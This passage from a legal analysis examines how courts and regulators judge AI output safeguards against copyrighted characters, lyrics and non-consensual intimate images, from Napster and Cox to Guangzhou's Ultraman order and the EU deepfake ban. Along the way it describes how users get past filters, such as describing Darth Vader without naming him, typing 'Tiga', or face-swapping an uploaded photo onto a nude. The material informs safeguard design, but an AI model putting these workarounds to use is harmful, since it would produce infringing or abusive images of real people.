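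The two percentages can both be right because they have different denominators. If the 174 files that Napster's filter missed were 0.6% of the protected files it should have caught, there were about 29,000 such files. The same 174 files are only 0.02% of all 950,000 files. A provider can similarly make an AI filter's reported success rate look better by counting the many requests that had nothing to do with a protected character.

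Napster appealed, arguing that the judge had invented a standard of "zero tolerance". Writing for the appeals court in *A&M Records v. Napster*, Judge Beezer (2002) upheld both the injunction and the shutdown. He explained that the standard covered only songs the record companies had identified, and that Napster had to do "everything feasible" to block those. The court also rejected the argument that Napster's existing design limited its duty. Napster could search its index and had the right to exclude users, and to avoid vicarious liability it had to use that power "to its fullest extent".

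Napster's duty began with notice, but after that the court imposed something close to a duty of result. The case doesn't establish that a 99.4% filter always falls short. Patel was enforcing an injunction against a company that the courts had already found likely to be liable, and whose users mostly came for the music it was supposed to block. The record companies' lawyer also said that a single missed song could reach millions of people. A picture of Darth Vader that an AI model still generates goes first to one user, though that user can post it anywhere.

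### Grokster, Cox and the failure to act

After Napster's troubles, companies such as Grokster and StreamCast distributed file-sharing software that had no central index, so they could not search their users' files as Napster had. Neither tried to develop a filter. The Supreme Court held in 2005 that a company that promotes a product for infringing use is liable for the infringement that follows. It found substantial evidence that both companies had done so, including that they courted former Napster users and earned more from advertising as use of the software grew. The Court thought the lack of filtering underscored their intent, but added that failing to take preventive steps could not by itself make a company contributorily liable.

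In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, the US Supreme Court made that qualification a firm limit. Cox supplies internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices linking subscribers' connections to infringement. Cox's policy was to warn subscribers, then suspend their service, and consider ending it after 13 notices. In that period, it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion for 10,017 works, or nearly $100,000 each.

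The Court reversed. It held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A claimant can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is tailored to it, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, but only seven joined this reasoning.

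Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it, which Sony disputed. The Court did not rule on whether 98% was enough, because on its reasoning Cox had no duty to reach any percentage. It mentioned the warnings and suspensions only as evidence that Cox had discouraged infringement rather than induced it. Cox won and Napster lost, despite Napster's higher reported figure of 99.4%, because their legal positions differed.

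Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the outcome but criticised the rule. She argued that earlier cases had left room for liability for knowingly aiding another's wrong, and that Congress had meant its safe harbour to give internet providers a reason to take reasonable steps against infringement. Under the new rule, she wrote, a provider could sell connections to every known infringer "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement". The law professor Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seemingly rejected the older test, which required both knowledge and a material contribution. If he is right, the part of the 2001 Napster ruling that rested on knowledge of specific files is no longer safe to rely on.

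AI companies quickly relied on the decision. In June 2026 the New York Times dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI, according to *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) on the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports that Midjourney asked a court to reject the studios' contributory claim, arguing that there was no evidence that it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it. The decision does not protect every AI company from such claims. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes a claim against the chip maker NVIDIA that survived because the company's software toolkit allegedly included scripts that fetched a dataset containing pirated books. The judge focused on what those scripts did rather than on the toolkit's many lawful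 uses.

Under *Cox*, if the user makes the output, an AI provider may need no filter to avoid contributory liability, provided it doesn't promote infringement. If the provider makes the output, a filter that blocks 99% of infringing images is no defence for the remaining 1%. Between these two positions, the studios' best route may be vicarious liability, which the Supreme Court did not consider in *Cox*. The lower court had already rejected that claim because Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement. Cox's subscribers pay for a connection whatever they do with it, but a studio could argue that people subscribe to an image service partly because it draws famous characters. The provider also has far more control than Cox did, since it runs the model that produces each picture. An effective filter would then help to prove that the provider could have stopped the infringement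 it allowed.

### Telekabel and blocking that users can get around

European courts can order an intermediary to help stop infringement even if the intermediary is not liable. In Austria, two film companies asked for an order making the internet provider UPC Telekabel block kino.to, a site that offered their films without permission. The first court specified the technical methods. The appeal court instead banned the provider from giving its customers access to the site and let it choose how to comply. JIPLP's *UPC Telekabel Wien* (2014), a note on an intellectual property law blog, explains that Austrian lawyers call such an order an *Erfolgsverbot*, a ban on an outcome. If users still reached the site, the provider could avoid a penalty by proving that it had taken all reasonable measures.

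In *UPC Telekabel v Constantin Film* (2014), an internet provider objected to a blocking order because users could get around any block and some blocks cost too much. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the order might not end the infringement completely, and that there might be no way to do so. It reasoned that the right to intellectual property is not absolute and has to be balanced against the provider's freedom to run its business and users' freedom of information. The measures still had to prevent access to the films, or at least make it difficult and seriously discourage users from seeking it. They also had to be strictly targeted, so that people using the service lawfully kept their access to information.

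This order began as a duty of result and ended as a duty of reasonable care, with the internet provider carrying the burden of proof. An AI provider could likewise argue that its filter need not be perfect if getting the model to produce Darth Vader takes enough effort to deter most users. But the Court thought the defence justified partly because an internet provider "is not the author of the infringement". An AI provider that copies a lyric into its own weights, or makes an infringing picture itself, has a much weaker claim to that leniency. German law leaves some room for care, since courts there fine a company for breaching an injunction only if it was at fault, but this limits only the penalty, not the prohibition.

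The Austrian judges also asked whether a court could order specific measures that were expensive and that users could easily get around without technical knowledge. The Court did not answer because it accepted the general order. *Telekabel* is therefore good authority for a block that takes some effort to defeat, but it gives little support to a name filter that a user can get around by typing "tall figure in a black mask and cape".

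### Locks that are "effective" after someone breaks them

Anti-circumvention law tolerates imperfect technology even more readily. American law forbids people to break a lock that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Under the statute, a lock does so if its ordinary operation requires a key or process authorised by the copyright owner for access. The distributors of DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, argued that the encryption was not effective because anyone could now open it. A federal judge in New York rejected the argument in 2000 because it would have limited the law's protection to locks that nobody had broken.

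In this setting, "effective" describes how a measure works, not how often it succeeds. In *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Stein (2025) applied the same law to robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated programs not to collect its pages. Barry Sookman explains that, under the ruling, ignoring this file does not breach the ban on circumvention. The file contains a request but does nothing to keep a program out, whereas even a weak lock on a disc can qualify as an effective measure.

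This generous definition does little to help an AI provider. Anti-circumvention law applies to the person who breaks a lock, and is meant to help copyright owners who have chosen to use one. It does not set out how strong a lock a company must use to avoid liability for its own copies. A user who rewords a prompt to get past Midjourney's filter is also unlikely to be breaking this law, because the studio did not authorise the filter as a lock on its films.

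### Where the comparisons break down

These older measures all applied to something a court could identify: a list of songs in Napster, a named website in UPC Telekabel, and a particular film on each DVD. People could disagree about whether a file contained a song, but rarely for long. A filter for Darth Vader has no such list, because it has to classify pictures that nobody has made before.

There is also no formula for substantial similarity that such a filter could apply. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a colour scheme, which may be a problem to copy from one work but harmless to copy from another. A court could order Napster to reach zero infringement and then count the songs that got through, but two honest experts could disagree on how many pictures in the same sample infringe.

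Because a concept has no fixed edge, a filter's success rate is also easy to change. Suppose a provider tests its filter on 1,000 prompts that name Darth Vader, and ten pictures of him get through. The filter is 99% effective. If a studio then adds 1,000 prompts that only describe him, and 300 more pictures get through, the same filter is 84.5% effective over all 2,000 prompts. The figure depends on which prompts a judge thinks users are likely to try.

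The three running examples differ in how easily they can be defined. A lyric is much like a song on Napster's list because the owner can hand over the exact text, so a court could fairly demand near-perfect blocking after notice. The classmate's face is also a specific target once the provider has a record of it for comparison. Darth Vader is the hardest to define because even thousands of images from Disney wouldn't settle how similar a villain in black armour must be to count as him.

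An AI service generates the picture on its own computers, whereas Napster's users held the infringing files and UPC Telekabel's customers sought out someone else's website. This difference favours the rightholder because it is harder for the provider to present itself as a bystander, even though it is less clear what the provider must block.

### What makes a safeguard reasonable

Bogen and colleagues expect judges and regulators to look for "reasonable best efforts" rather than perfect results, and to focus on the steps a developer took when something went wrong. This is a prediction about policy, not a rule that copyright courts already apply. Where a law does depend on reasonableness, as in the EU AI Act's safeguard test for intimate images, the older cases suggest considering cost, the state of the art, foreseeable misuse, control over the system and harm to lawful uses.

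Cost matters in relation to the harm a measure would prevent. American negligence law has a well-known formula for this, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A person should take a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose a better filter costs $1,000 a day and raises the success rate on Darth Vader from 99% to 99.9%, stopping 90 more of the 10,000 pictures. If each picture costs Disney $2 in lost licensing, the benefit is $180 a day and the formula does not require the upgrade. If the filter instead prevented one fake nude picture of a private person each month, and a court valued that harm at $50,000, the benefit would be about $1,670 a day and the formula would require it. These figures are invented, and courts rarely have such exact numbers, but they show why the same leak rate can be acceptable for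 Darth Vader and unacceptable for the classmate. Under *Telekabel*, the provider's resources also count, because the Court did not want to demand "unbearable sacrifices".

What a careful provider should do changes as technology improves. Napster's name filter became indefensible once audio recognition was available, and a provider that still relies on a list of forbidden names may face the same criticism. *GenLaw 2024*, Grimmelmann's notes on a workshop that year, reports on researchers who tested safeguards against copyrighted characters. They found that rewriting prompts was about 50% effective, and that effectiveness rose to about 85% when they also supplied the characters' names as negative prompts, which steer the model away from what they name. A provider needs a good reason to leave out a simple addition that is known to help that much.

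A safeguard should withstand prompts that reflect foreseeable misuse. A provider should expect users to describe a character instead of naming him, or to upload a photograph of someone they know. The provider would be much harder to fault for missing an input that a computer found after thousands of attempts. Discussing privacy, Bogen and colleagues suggest that a test of reasonable effort would probably consider how difficult it is to extract the suppressed information, which experts could measure by deliberately attacking the system. This resembles the *Telekabel* standard of making access difficult, but a provider could rely on this test only if someone had tried to get past the measure.

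Control matters because no one can be expected to use a power they lack. The Supreme Court stressed that Cox could not tell which person in a household or coffee shop was using a connection, while Napster could search its own index. A hosted AI provider is closer to Napster, since it sees every prompt and can check every output. The developer of an open-weight model has that power only until release, so a court might judge only the tests the developer ran before then. But the developer chose to give up control, and a claimant could argue that a careful company would have kept the model hosted if it could not make the weights safe. The strength of that argument depends on how serious the likely harm is, because release also benefits lawful users, for example by letting them study the model.

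Finally, a safeguard can be too strict, as when a filter broad enough to catch every Darth Vader also refuses parodies and other villains. Large penalties give providers good reason to block too much, and rightholders are left with little to complain about when they do. In *Telekabel*, the Court saw that if an internet provider blocks more than it should, the film companies will be satisfied and no judge will review the block. It therefore required national courts to let internet users bring their own challenges to the measures.

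## How copyright courts and regulators treat filters and other safeguards

American courts have so far considered AI safeguards mainly as evidence about fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on its market. They are more likely to excuse a "transformative" use, meaning one that adds something with a new purpose. A safeguard can affect how judges assess purpose, amount and market effect, because each depends partly on how much of the work reaches the public. A Chinese court has ordered a company to improve its filter, and authorities in Japan and the EU have set out what they expect of safeguards outside litigation.

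### Bartz v Anthropic: a filter over memorised books

Three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train the models behind its chatbot, Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in his *Order on Fair Use* that the training was fair use. He assumed for the sake of argument that each model had memorised the books it trained on and could have reproduced them almost word for word.

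Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to filter prompts and answers. Alsup found that this software ensured "no infringing output ever reached the users". He compared it to the limits in Google Books, a search service that shows only snippets of scanned books and that an appeals court had held to be fair use.

The filter was a factor in the ruling, but Alsup did not have to decide whether it worked well enough. The authors never alleged that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy, so the two sides had no reason to argue about whether rewritten prompts could get past the filter or how often it failed. Alsup wrote that infringing outputs would have made it "a different case", which the authors remained free to bring. A company facing a claim about an output therefore can't rely on *Bartz* to show that a filter is a defence.

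The ruling is more useful to a company accused of keeping copies in its weights. Alsup reasoned that if training reasonably required copies inside the model, those copies shared the training's transformative purpose. Anthropic could leave the memorised text in the model, provided users did not receive it. A few months later, the Munich court took the opposite view of memorised lyrics.

Filters could not address how Anthropic had obtained many of the books. It had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent library, and Alsup held that the later training did not excuse this. The parties settled for $1.5 billion, and the law firm BakerHostetler's case summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, lists a fairness hearing for 23 April 2026.

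### Kadrey v Meta: training a model not to recite

Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a similar case, brought by thirteen authors against Meta over its Llama models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) describes a different kind of safeguard from the one in *Bartz*. After the main training, Meta trained its models further so that they would not memorise and output certain text, including copyrighted text. It called these efforts "mitigations". Because training changes the weights, every downloaded copy of Llama includes the mitigations.

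Meta's expert tested Llama with prompts designed to make a model recite its training data and never obtained more than 50 tokens, counted here as words and punctuation marks, from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert obtained 50 tokens in 60% of tests with the Llama model most prone to reciting, but agreed that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books. Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books.

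He relied on this limit three times. The authors argued that Llama repackaged their books, and he answered that a model that reproduces so little of the books does not repackage them. Meta had copied the books in full, but he thought the amount mattered less when users received almost none of it. He also cited the limit in rejecting the argument that readers would use Llama instead of buying the books. He pointed out that the courts had allowed Google Books even though users could see up to 16% of a book in scattered snippets.

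The significance of 50 words depends on the length of the work. Fifty words are 0.05% of a 100,000-word novel but a fifth of a 250-word song lyric, where they may be the whole chorus. Chhabria noted that a short passage can still matter if it is "the heart of" the work. Meta's mitigations would therefore have been much weaker evidence in a case about songs.

The experts also tested the models with prompts. But anyone who downloads Llama can train it further, and the recovery experiments show that such training can bring back text a model no longer produces when prompted. The 50-token limit is good evidence of what users could get from Llama at the time, but weaker evidence of what its weights retained.

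Chhabria thought the authors had missed their best argument, which was market dilution. He reasoned that a model trained on books can help people write huge numbers of competing books, which may take sales from the originals without copying a protected sentence. Even a filter that catches every infringing passage would not stop this, because the competing books don't infringe. Meta won because the authors offered no evidence that dilution had harmed them. Alsup had dismissed the same concern by comparing it to teaching schoolchildren to write, a comparison Chhabria called inapt.

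If other judges follow Chhabria, a company with a perfect filter could still lose on fair use. His ruling binds only the thirteen authors, and it left open their claim that Meta distributed pirated books to others while downloading them.

The U.S. Copyright Office discussed such safeguards, which it calls guardrails, in its May 2025 report on AI training. It reasoned that copying whole works should weigh less heavily against a developer if effective limits stop the model from outputting protected material from them. But it also treated market dilution as a serious concern, and concluded that some commercial training on vast numbers of works to make competing content goes beyond fair use. On this view, an effective guardrail strengthens a developer's fair use defense but doesn't guarantee that it succeeds. The Office didn't set a percentage threshold for when a guardrail counts as effective.

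### Concord v Anthropic: an agreed order on guardrails

Music publishers including Concord and Universal sued Anthropic in October 2023, listing 500 songs whose lyrics they said it had copied. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. It would have required Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails against printing lyrics and to stop training future models on the publishers' lyrics.

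The parties settled the first part themselves, and Judge Eumi Lee approved their agreement on 2 January 2025. Under Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic must maintain its guardrails on current products and apply them consistently to text input and output in new models. It may change how they work as long as the changes "do not materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails".

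The publishers may also write to Anthropic at any point in the case to report that the guardrails are letting lyrics through. Anthropic must then investigate quickly and give a detailed written answer that either explains when and how it will fix the problem or states clearly that it does not intend to. The publishers can ask the judge to step in, and she can enforce the agreement.

The agreement is a remedy, though a temporary and negotiated one, and Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing. It does not require Anthropic to prevent every lyric from appearing or, unlike notice and takedown, to block a song once it is reported. Its standard is relative to how well the earlier guardrails worked. If they stopped 95 of 100 requests for lyrics in January 2025 and a later version stopped 80, the publishers could argue that Anthropic had materially weakened them. But the agreement records no starting figure,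 so the publishers would first have to establish how well the old version worked.

The wording favours filters over changes to the weights. Even if Anthropic trained a new model never to recite lyrics, it would still have to apply guardrails to the model's inputs and outputs.

Lee refused the rest of the injunction in March 2025. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* explains that her order covered only lyrics as training data, because the agreement had resolved the dispute over outputs. According to MLex's *Anthropic defeats US preliminary injunction motion from music publishers* (2025), she found that the requested order risked being too broad and that the publishers had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without it. The complaint listed 500 songs, but the publishers control millions, and Lee called the details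 of the proposed order "elusive and poorly defined", as quoted by TechTarget.

The publishers also argued that the training was damaging their ability to sell licences. She replied that they were asking her to define a licensing market while fair use "remains unsettled", according to Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all*. The refusal does not rule out a court ordering a developer to exclude works from training. An order limited to a list of named songs, made after a finding of infringement, would avoid much of what troubled her.

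### When a guardrail becomes evidence of knowledge

The publishers also cited the guardrails as evidence that Anthropic knew about users' infringement. They alleged that the company had collected users' prompts and Claude's answers to build and improve the guardrails, so it must have seen people obtaining lyrics. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion* quotes Lee's conclusion that, on these allegations, Anthropic "had actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement". She therefore let the claims over users' infringement go ahead in October 2025.

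A rule like this could discourage companies from monitoring their own safeguards, because a company that never checks its filter learns nothing a claimant can use. But the Supreme Court's *Cox* decision in March 2026 made a company's knowledge much less important. The publishers dropped both their claims based on users' infringement in April, the night before Anthropic filed its main brief, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

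The remaining claim is that Anthropic itself infringes. Anthropic argues that training on lyrics is fair use and that whoever prompts Claude makes any resulting copy. It also says that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed outputs and that it has strengthened its guardrails over time. If Lee accepts that users make the copies, the outputs will give the publishers no claim against Anthropic, and the quality of its guardrails will matter only to fair use. If she decides that Anthropic makes them, its guardrails will not excuse the lyrics that got through.

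Lee heard argument on 21 October 2026 and did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue. The publishers also argue that Claude can write competing lyrics, so the case may test Chhabria's dilution theory. Anthropic has cited Universal's March 2026 statement to investors that it saw no sign of AI materially diluting royalties.

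The publishers filed another complaint over more than 20,000 songs, which also names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A judge dismissed it but allowed them to amend it, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

### Midjourney and the filter it did not build

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, alleging that it already has technology to stop its service producing violent or nude images and could use similar measures for their characters, but does not. They also allege that other AI services adopted such measures after complaints, while Midjourney kept releasing new versions. Warner Bros. sued separately in September 2025, alleging that Midjourney at first stopped users from turning some protected images into videos, then lifted the restriction.

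These allegations suggest that Midjourney has the power to prevent infringement, which matters for vicarious liability, and that it chose not to, which could help the studios prove wilful infringement and raise the damages. They help less with contributory liability, because under *Cox* a failure to filter is not enough to establish it.

A classifier can usually recognise nudity from the picture alone, but whether a picture of a character such as Darth Vader infringes copyright may also depend on why someone made it. Midjourney argues in its defence that people have lawful reasons to make pictures of famous characters, such as fan art and social criticism. This is a fair objection to blocking every such picture, but a weaker reason for having no character filter at all, because a provider could at least refuse direct requests for a studio's best-known characters and let users appeal.

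The court is still far from deciding these points. The studios have told it that Midjourney's request to reject the contributory claim misreads *Cox*, which still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The request was still pending in mid-October. An order of 29 September requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers all the images, videos and captions used to train versions 4 to 8, PayAuthors reports. The captions could show how many pictures were labelled with a character's name, and so how easily Midjourney could have found them.

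### Guangzhou: a court orders a better filter

A court in southern China has already issued the kind of order that the American studios want. The Chinese licensee of Ultraman, a superhero created by the Japanese company Tsuburaya Productions, sued the operator of the website Tab, which offered paying members an AI image service. When asked to generate Ultraman, the service produced pictures that closely resembled the character. Other prompts produced images that combined him with other characters or styles.

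On 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held the operator, Tab, directly responsible for infringing the rights to reproduce and adapt the character, although Tab had not trained the model. Tab passed its users' requests to a model supplied by another company.

After the licensee sued, the operator added a filter that blocked some keywords. The court found that the filter had some effect, but that typing "Tiga", the name of a version of Ultraman, still produced infringing pictures. It therefore ordered the operator to extend its keyword filtering and take similar measures. These measures had to ensure that users who entered prompts related to Ultraman during normal use of the service could not get pictures substantially similar to the protected works.

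For ordinary prompts, this is a duty of result, so the operator could not defend a picture generated by the prompt "Tiga" by showing that its filter had blocked 99% of other requests. But the duty covers only normal use, so it does not extend to people who go to great lengths to defeat the filter, such as those who run a program to search for a string of words that gets through.

The court did not say whether normal prompts related to Ultraman include descriptions that don't name him. A user who asks for a giant silver and red hero with glowing oval eyes may well be thinking of Ultraman. In the EMMA experiments, such descriptions led edited models to draw many concepts that they no longer drew when given the name. If these descriptions count as normal prompts, a list of keywords will not be enough, and the operator will need to check the finished pictures.

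The licensee also asked the court to make the operator delete Ultraman material from its training data. The court refused because the operator had not trained the model and had no such data. That reasoning would not protect a developer that had trained its own model. The order also left the underlying model unchanged, so any other website using it could still offer Ultraman pictures until someone sued that site too.

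The court treated the safeguard mainly as a remedy, but it also counted the earlier lack of safeguards against the operator. It found that the operator had not taken reasonable care because it had no complaints channel, did not warn users about infringement and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. The court awarded the licensee 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 300,000 it had claimed, taking into account that the operator had tried to prevent further infringement after being sued.

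### Hangzhou: a platform for user-made models

In Hangzhou, the same licensee sued a different kind of platform, where users could upload pictures to train a LoRA, a small add-on that adjusts an image model's behaviour without replacing its main weights. Users could then share the add-on so that others could generate the same subject, and some had made and shared add-ons for Ultraman.

In September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform had helped its users infringe copyright but had not infringed directly. A higher court in Hangzhou upheld the decision that December. Liability depended on fault, so the judges considered what kind of service the platform ran, how it made money, how famous the work was, how obvious the infringement was and what the platform had done to prevent it. Ultraman is very well known in China, and the platform displayed Ultraman content where its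 operators would easily have seen it. The court held that the platform should have known about the infringement and had failed to take the necessary measures. It ordered the platform to stop the infringement and pay 30,000 yuan.

The Guangzhou operator was liable for what its service produced, and the Hangzhou platform for carelessness about what its users did. A good safeguard could therefore have been a defence in Hangzhou, even if it had missed an occasional Ultraman add-on.

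How much care a platform needs to take depends on how well known the character or artist is. An Ultraman or Darth Vader add-on is hard to overlook, especially if its title contains the name. A platform would have much less reason to notice an add-on made from a little-known illustrator's drawings until she complains.

Removal is also unusually simple for such a platform. When a character comes from a separate add-on, deleting that file removes most of what the user trained into the model without damaging anything else. But the main model may have learned Ultraman independently, and a user who kept the original pictures can train another add-on within minutes.

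### Japan: prevention affects who is responsible

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which oversees copyright policy, published *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* in 2024. The document doesn't bind judges. In the agency's view, the user who generates an infringing picture is normally the infringer, but a court may hold the service provider responsible in some circumstances.

According to the Agency, a provider is more likely to be responsible if its service often produces material similar to existing works, or if it knows that similar outputs are likely and does nothing to prevent them. It is less likely to be responsible if it has taken preventive measures, particularly if similar outputs are rare and appear only because a user deliberately sought them. Under this test, a provider whose service produces Darth Vader half the time in response to "menacing space villain"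 would be in a worse position than one whose service produces him only after a user repeatedly rewords prompts to get him.

The Agency therefore treats a safeguard as a factor in deciding who is responsible for an infringement. In the United States, that decision depends mostly on who started the process and how, so a provider gets little direct credit for preventing infringement. The Japanese approach gives providers a clearer reason to invest in filters, but it also leaves more uncertainty because the Agency doesn't say how often a model can produce infringing output before its provider is responsible.

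Safeguards can also affect whether an output counts as a copy. Japanese copyright law requires that the later work be based on the earlier one. The Agency presumes that it is if the model was trained on the earlier work, even if the user had never seen it. A user may be able to rebut this presumption by showing that technical measures guarantee that the model's outputs don't use the expression of its training works. This will be difficult in practice because claimants will usually sue over an output that closely resembles their work, and that resemblance is itself evidence that the measures failed.

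The Agency considers that a rightholder could ask a provider to refuse particular prompts or to prevent outputs similar to a work used in training, but normally can't demand that a trained model be destroyed. An exception may apply if the model is so likely to produce works similar to those it was trained on that the model itself counts as a copy of them.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, offers one voluntary way to meet this requirement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

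Signatories to the copyright chapter commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and to prohibiting infringing uses in their terms. Both commitments apply whether the company builds the model into its own product or supplies it to someone else.

This is a duty of reasonable care, since the safeguards have to be appropriate and proportionate but not perfect. It covers only the reproduction of training content, such as a lyric that a model memorised. It probably doesn't cover a protected drawing that a user uploads and asks the model to redraw, if the drawing was never in the training data.

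Under the code, a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence need not forbid infringing uses in the licence, since a ban might conflict with its terms. The developer can instead warn users in the accompanying documents not to use the model to infringe copyright. The commitment to technical safeguards still applies, but the developer can't run a filter on other people's computers, so it has to act before release, for example by removing duplicates from the training data or by training the model not to recite training text, as Meta did with Llama. The code doesn't list weight editing as a requirement, but it leaves developers of open models few alternatives.

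Signatories to the code must also name a contact person for rightholders and accept electronic complaints, including from collecting societies such as GEMA. They must handle sufficiently precise and substantiated complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. These complaints concern breaches of the code's commitments, and a report alone doesn't oblige the company to block a work.

Signing the code is not a defence to copyright infringement. The Commission can take a company's safeguards into account when it supervises compliance with the AI Act, but national courts still apply copyright law. A court that agreed with the Munich judges could find that a signatory had infringed by keeping a lyric in its model's weights, even if its safeguards followed the code exactly.

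### Orders that would require changes to the weights

None of these courts has ordered a developer to edit a model's weights. The Munich court's order against OpenAI came closest, but OpenAI could comply by editing the weights, retraining the models or withdrawing them. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria accepted the effects of Meta's further training as evidence for fair use, the clearest example so far of a judge giving a developer credit for a safeguard inside the weights. He relied on test results and did not have to decide whether the training had removed the text from Llama or only stopped Llama from reproducing it.

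Chinese regulation goes a little further than the courts. The national rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it and to correct the problem through measures such as training the model further. Ordering this in the Guangzhou case would have been of little use, because the company only had access to the model through its supplier.

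Filters are also easier for a court to supervise than removal from a model's weights. In the Guangzhou case, typing one extra name showed that the first filter fell short, and anyone can repeat that test after the operator improves it. An order to remove Ultraman from the weights would be much harder to check, because a model that no longer generates him when prompted may do so again after further training. To enforce such an order, a judge would need experts to examine the model, and the parties would first have to agree on what counts as removal.

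## What likeness and intimate-image laws require of AI systems

The Guangzhou court ordered a company to keep one famous superhero out of its pictures, and the model behind the service had learned that superhero in training. But a private person's face, such as the classmate's, usually comes from a photograph the user uploads.

Many image editors work by inpainting. The software marks the part of the photograph to replace, such as the clothes. The model then generates new pixels for that area, guided by the prompt and the surrounding picture, so that skin tone, pose and light match. The person's face stays the same because the software changes nothing outside the marked area. Some newer editors redraw the whole photograph according to the instruction, but they still get the face from the upload.

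A fake nude of the classmate therefore combines her face, which the user supplies, with a naked body, which the model supplies. Removing nudity from the weights is usually more useful than erasing the classmate, because the system does not rely on the weights for her face. But removing nudity does not stop face-swapping, where the user can supply both her photograph and an existing nude of someone else, and the model only has to fit her face onto the other person's head. To prevent that, a provider has to restrict face-swapping itself or check the input and output images.

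Removing nudity from the weights damages other concepts and also removes much that the law does not generally prohibit, such as painted nudes and medical drawings. The new laws mostly target realistic intimate pictures of real people who did not agree to them. Since a provider can't tell from a photograph whether the person consented, it will usually need a cruder rule, such as refusing to add nudity to any uploaded photograph of a person. This will turn away some adults who wanted such a picture of themselves.

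### What the EU ban covers

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, where the material shows the person's intimate parts or shows them in sexually explicit activity. The ban covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added the ban to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices as Article 5(1)(ba).

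Recital 12, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, narrows most of these terms. "Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, not to the scene, so a believable nude of the classmate standing on Mars would count, but a cartoon of her would not. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban therefore doesn't cover a picture that puts her in a bikini, in an evening gown or at a party she never attended, unless it also shows sexually explicit activity. For those pictures, she has to rely on national rights to her image and privacy, which the ban leaves in place.

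The depicted person's consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the particular generation or manipulation. A person's earlier agreement to pose nude does not allow someone to make new pictures of them with AI.

Article 5(1b) excludes manipulation that neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity shown. The recital's examples are minor edits to an existing intimate picture, such as a new background or better contrast. A regulator would have good reason to reject this exception as a defence for a face swap, because pasting the classmate's face onto an existing nude creates a new intimate picture of a different identifiable person. That is the harm point (ba) targets, and none of the recital's examples changes who is depicted. The text could have been clearer, though, since a face swap exposes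 no more of the body than the original picture did and might seem to fall within the exception if read literally.

If the classmate is under 18, point (bb) applies instead. It bans systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. National law can still allow narrow uses, including testing whether a system complies with the ban.

### When a general-purpose system breaks the ban

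Ordinary image generators can usually be made to produce unlawful images, so a ban on every system that can do so would have covered most of the industry. Article 5(1a) instead limits the provider's liability to two situations.

The provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to generate the forbidden material, as so-called nudifiers are. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), a German digital rights news site's guide to the ban, describes services that need only an email address and an ordinary portrait and offer the first few pictures for free. A content filter would hardly help such a provider, because its product is meant to make the images the filter would block. A company that makes intimate pictures of consenting adults can operate, but under the recital it should have a reliable way to collect and prove the depicted person's consent.

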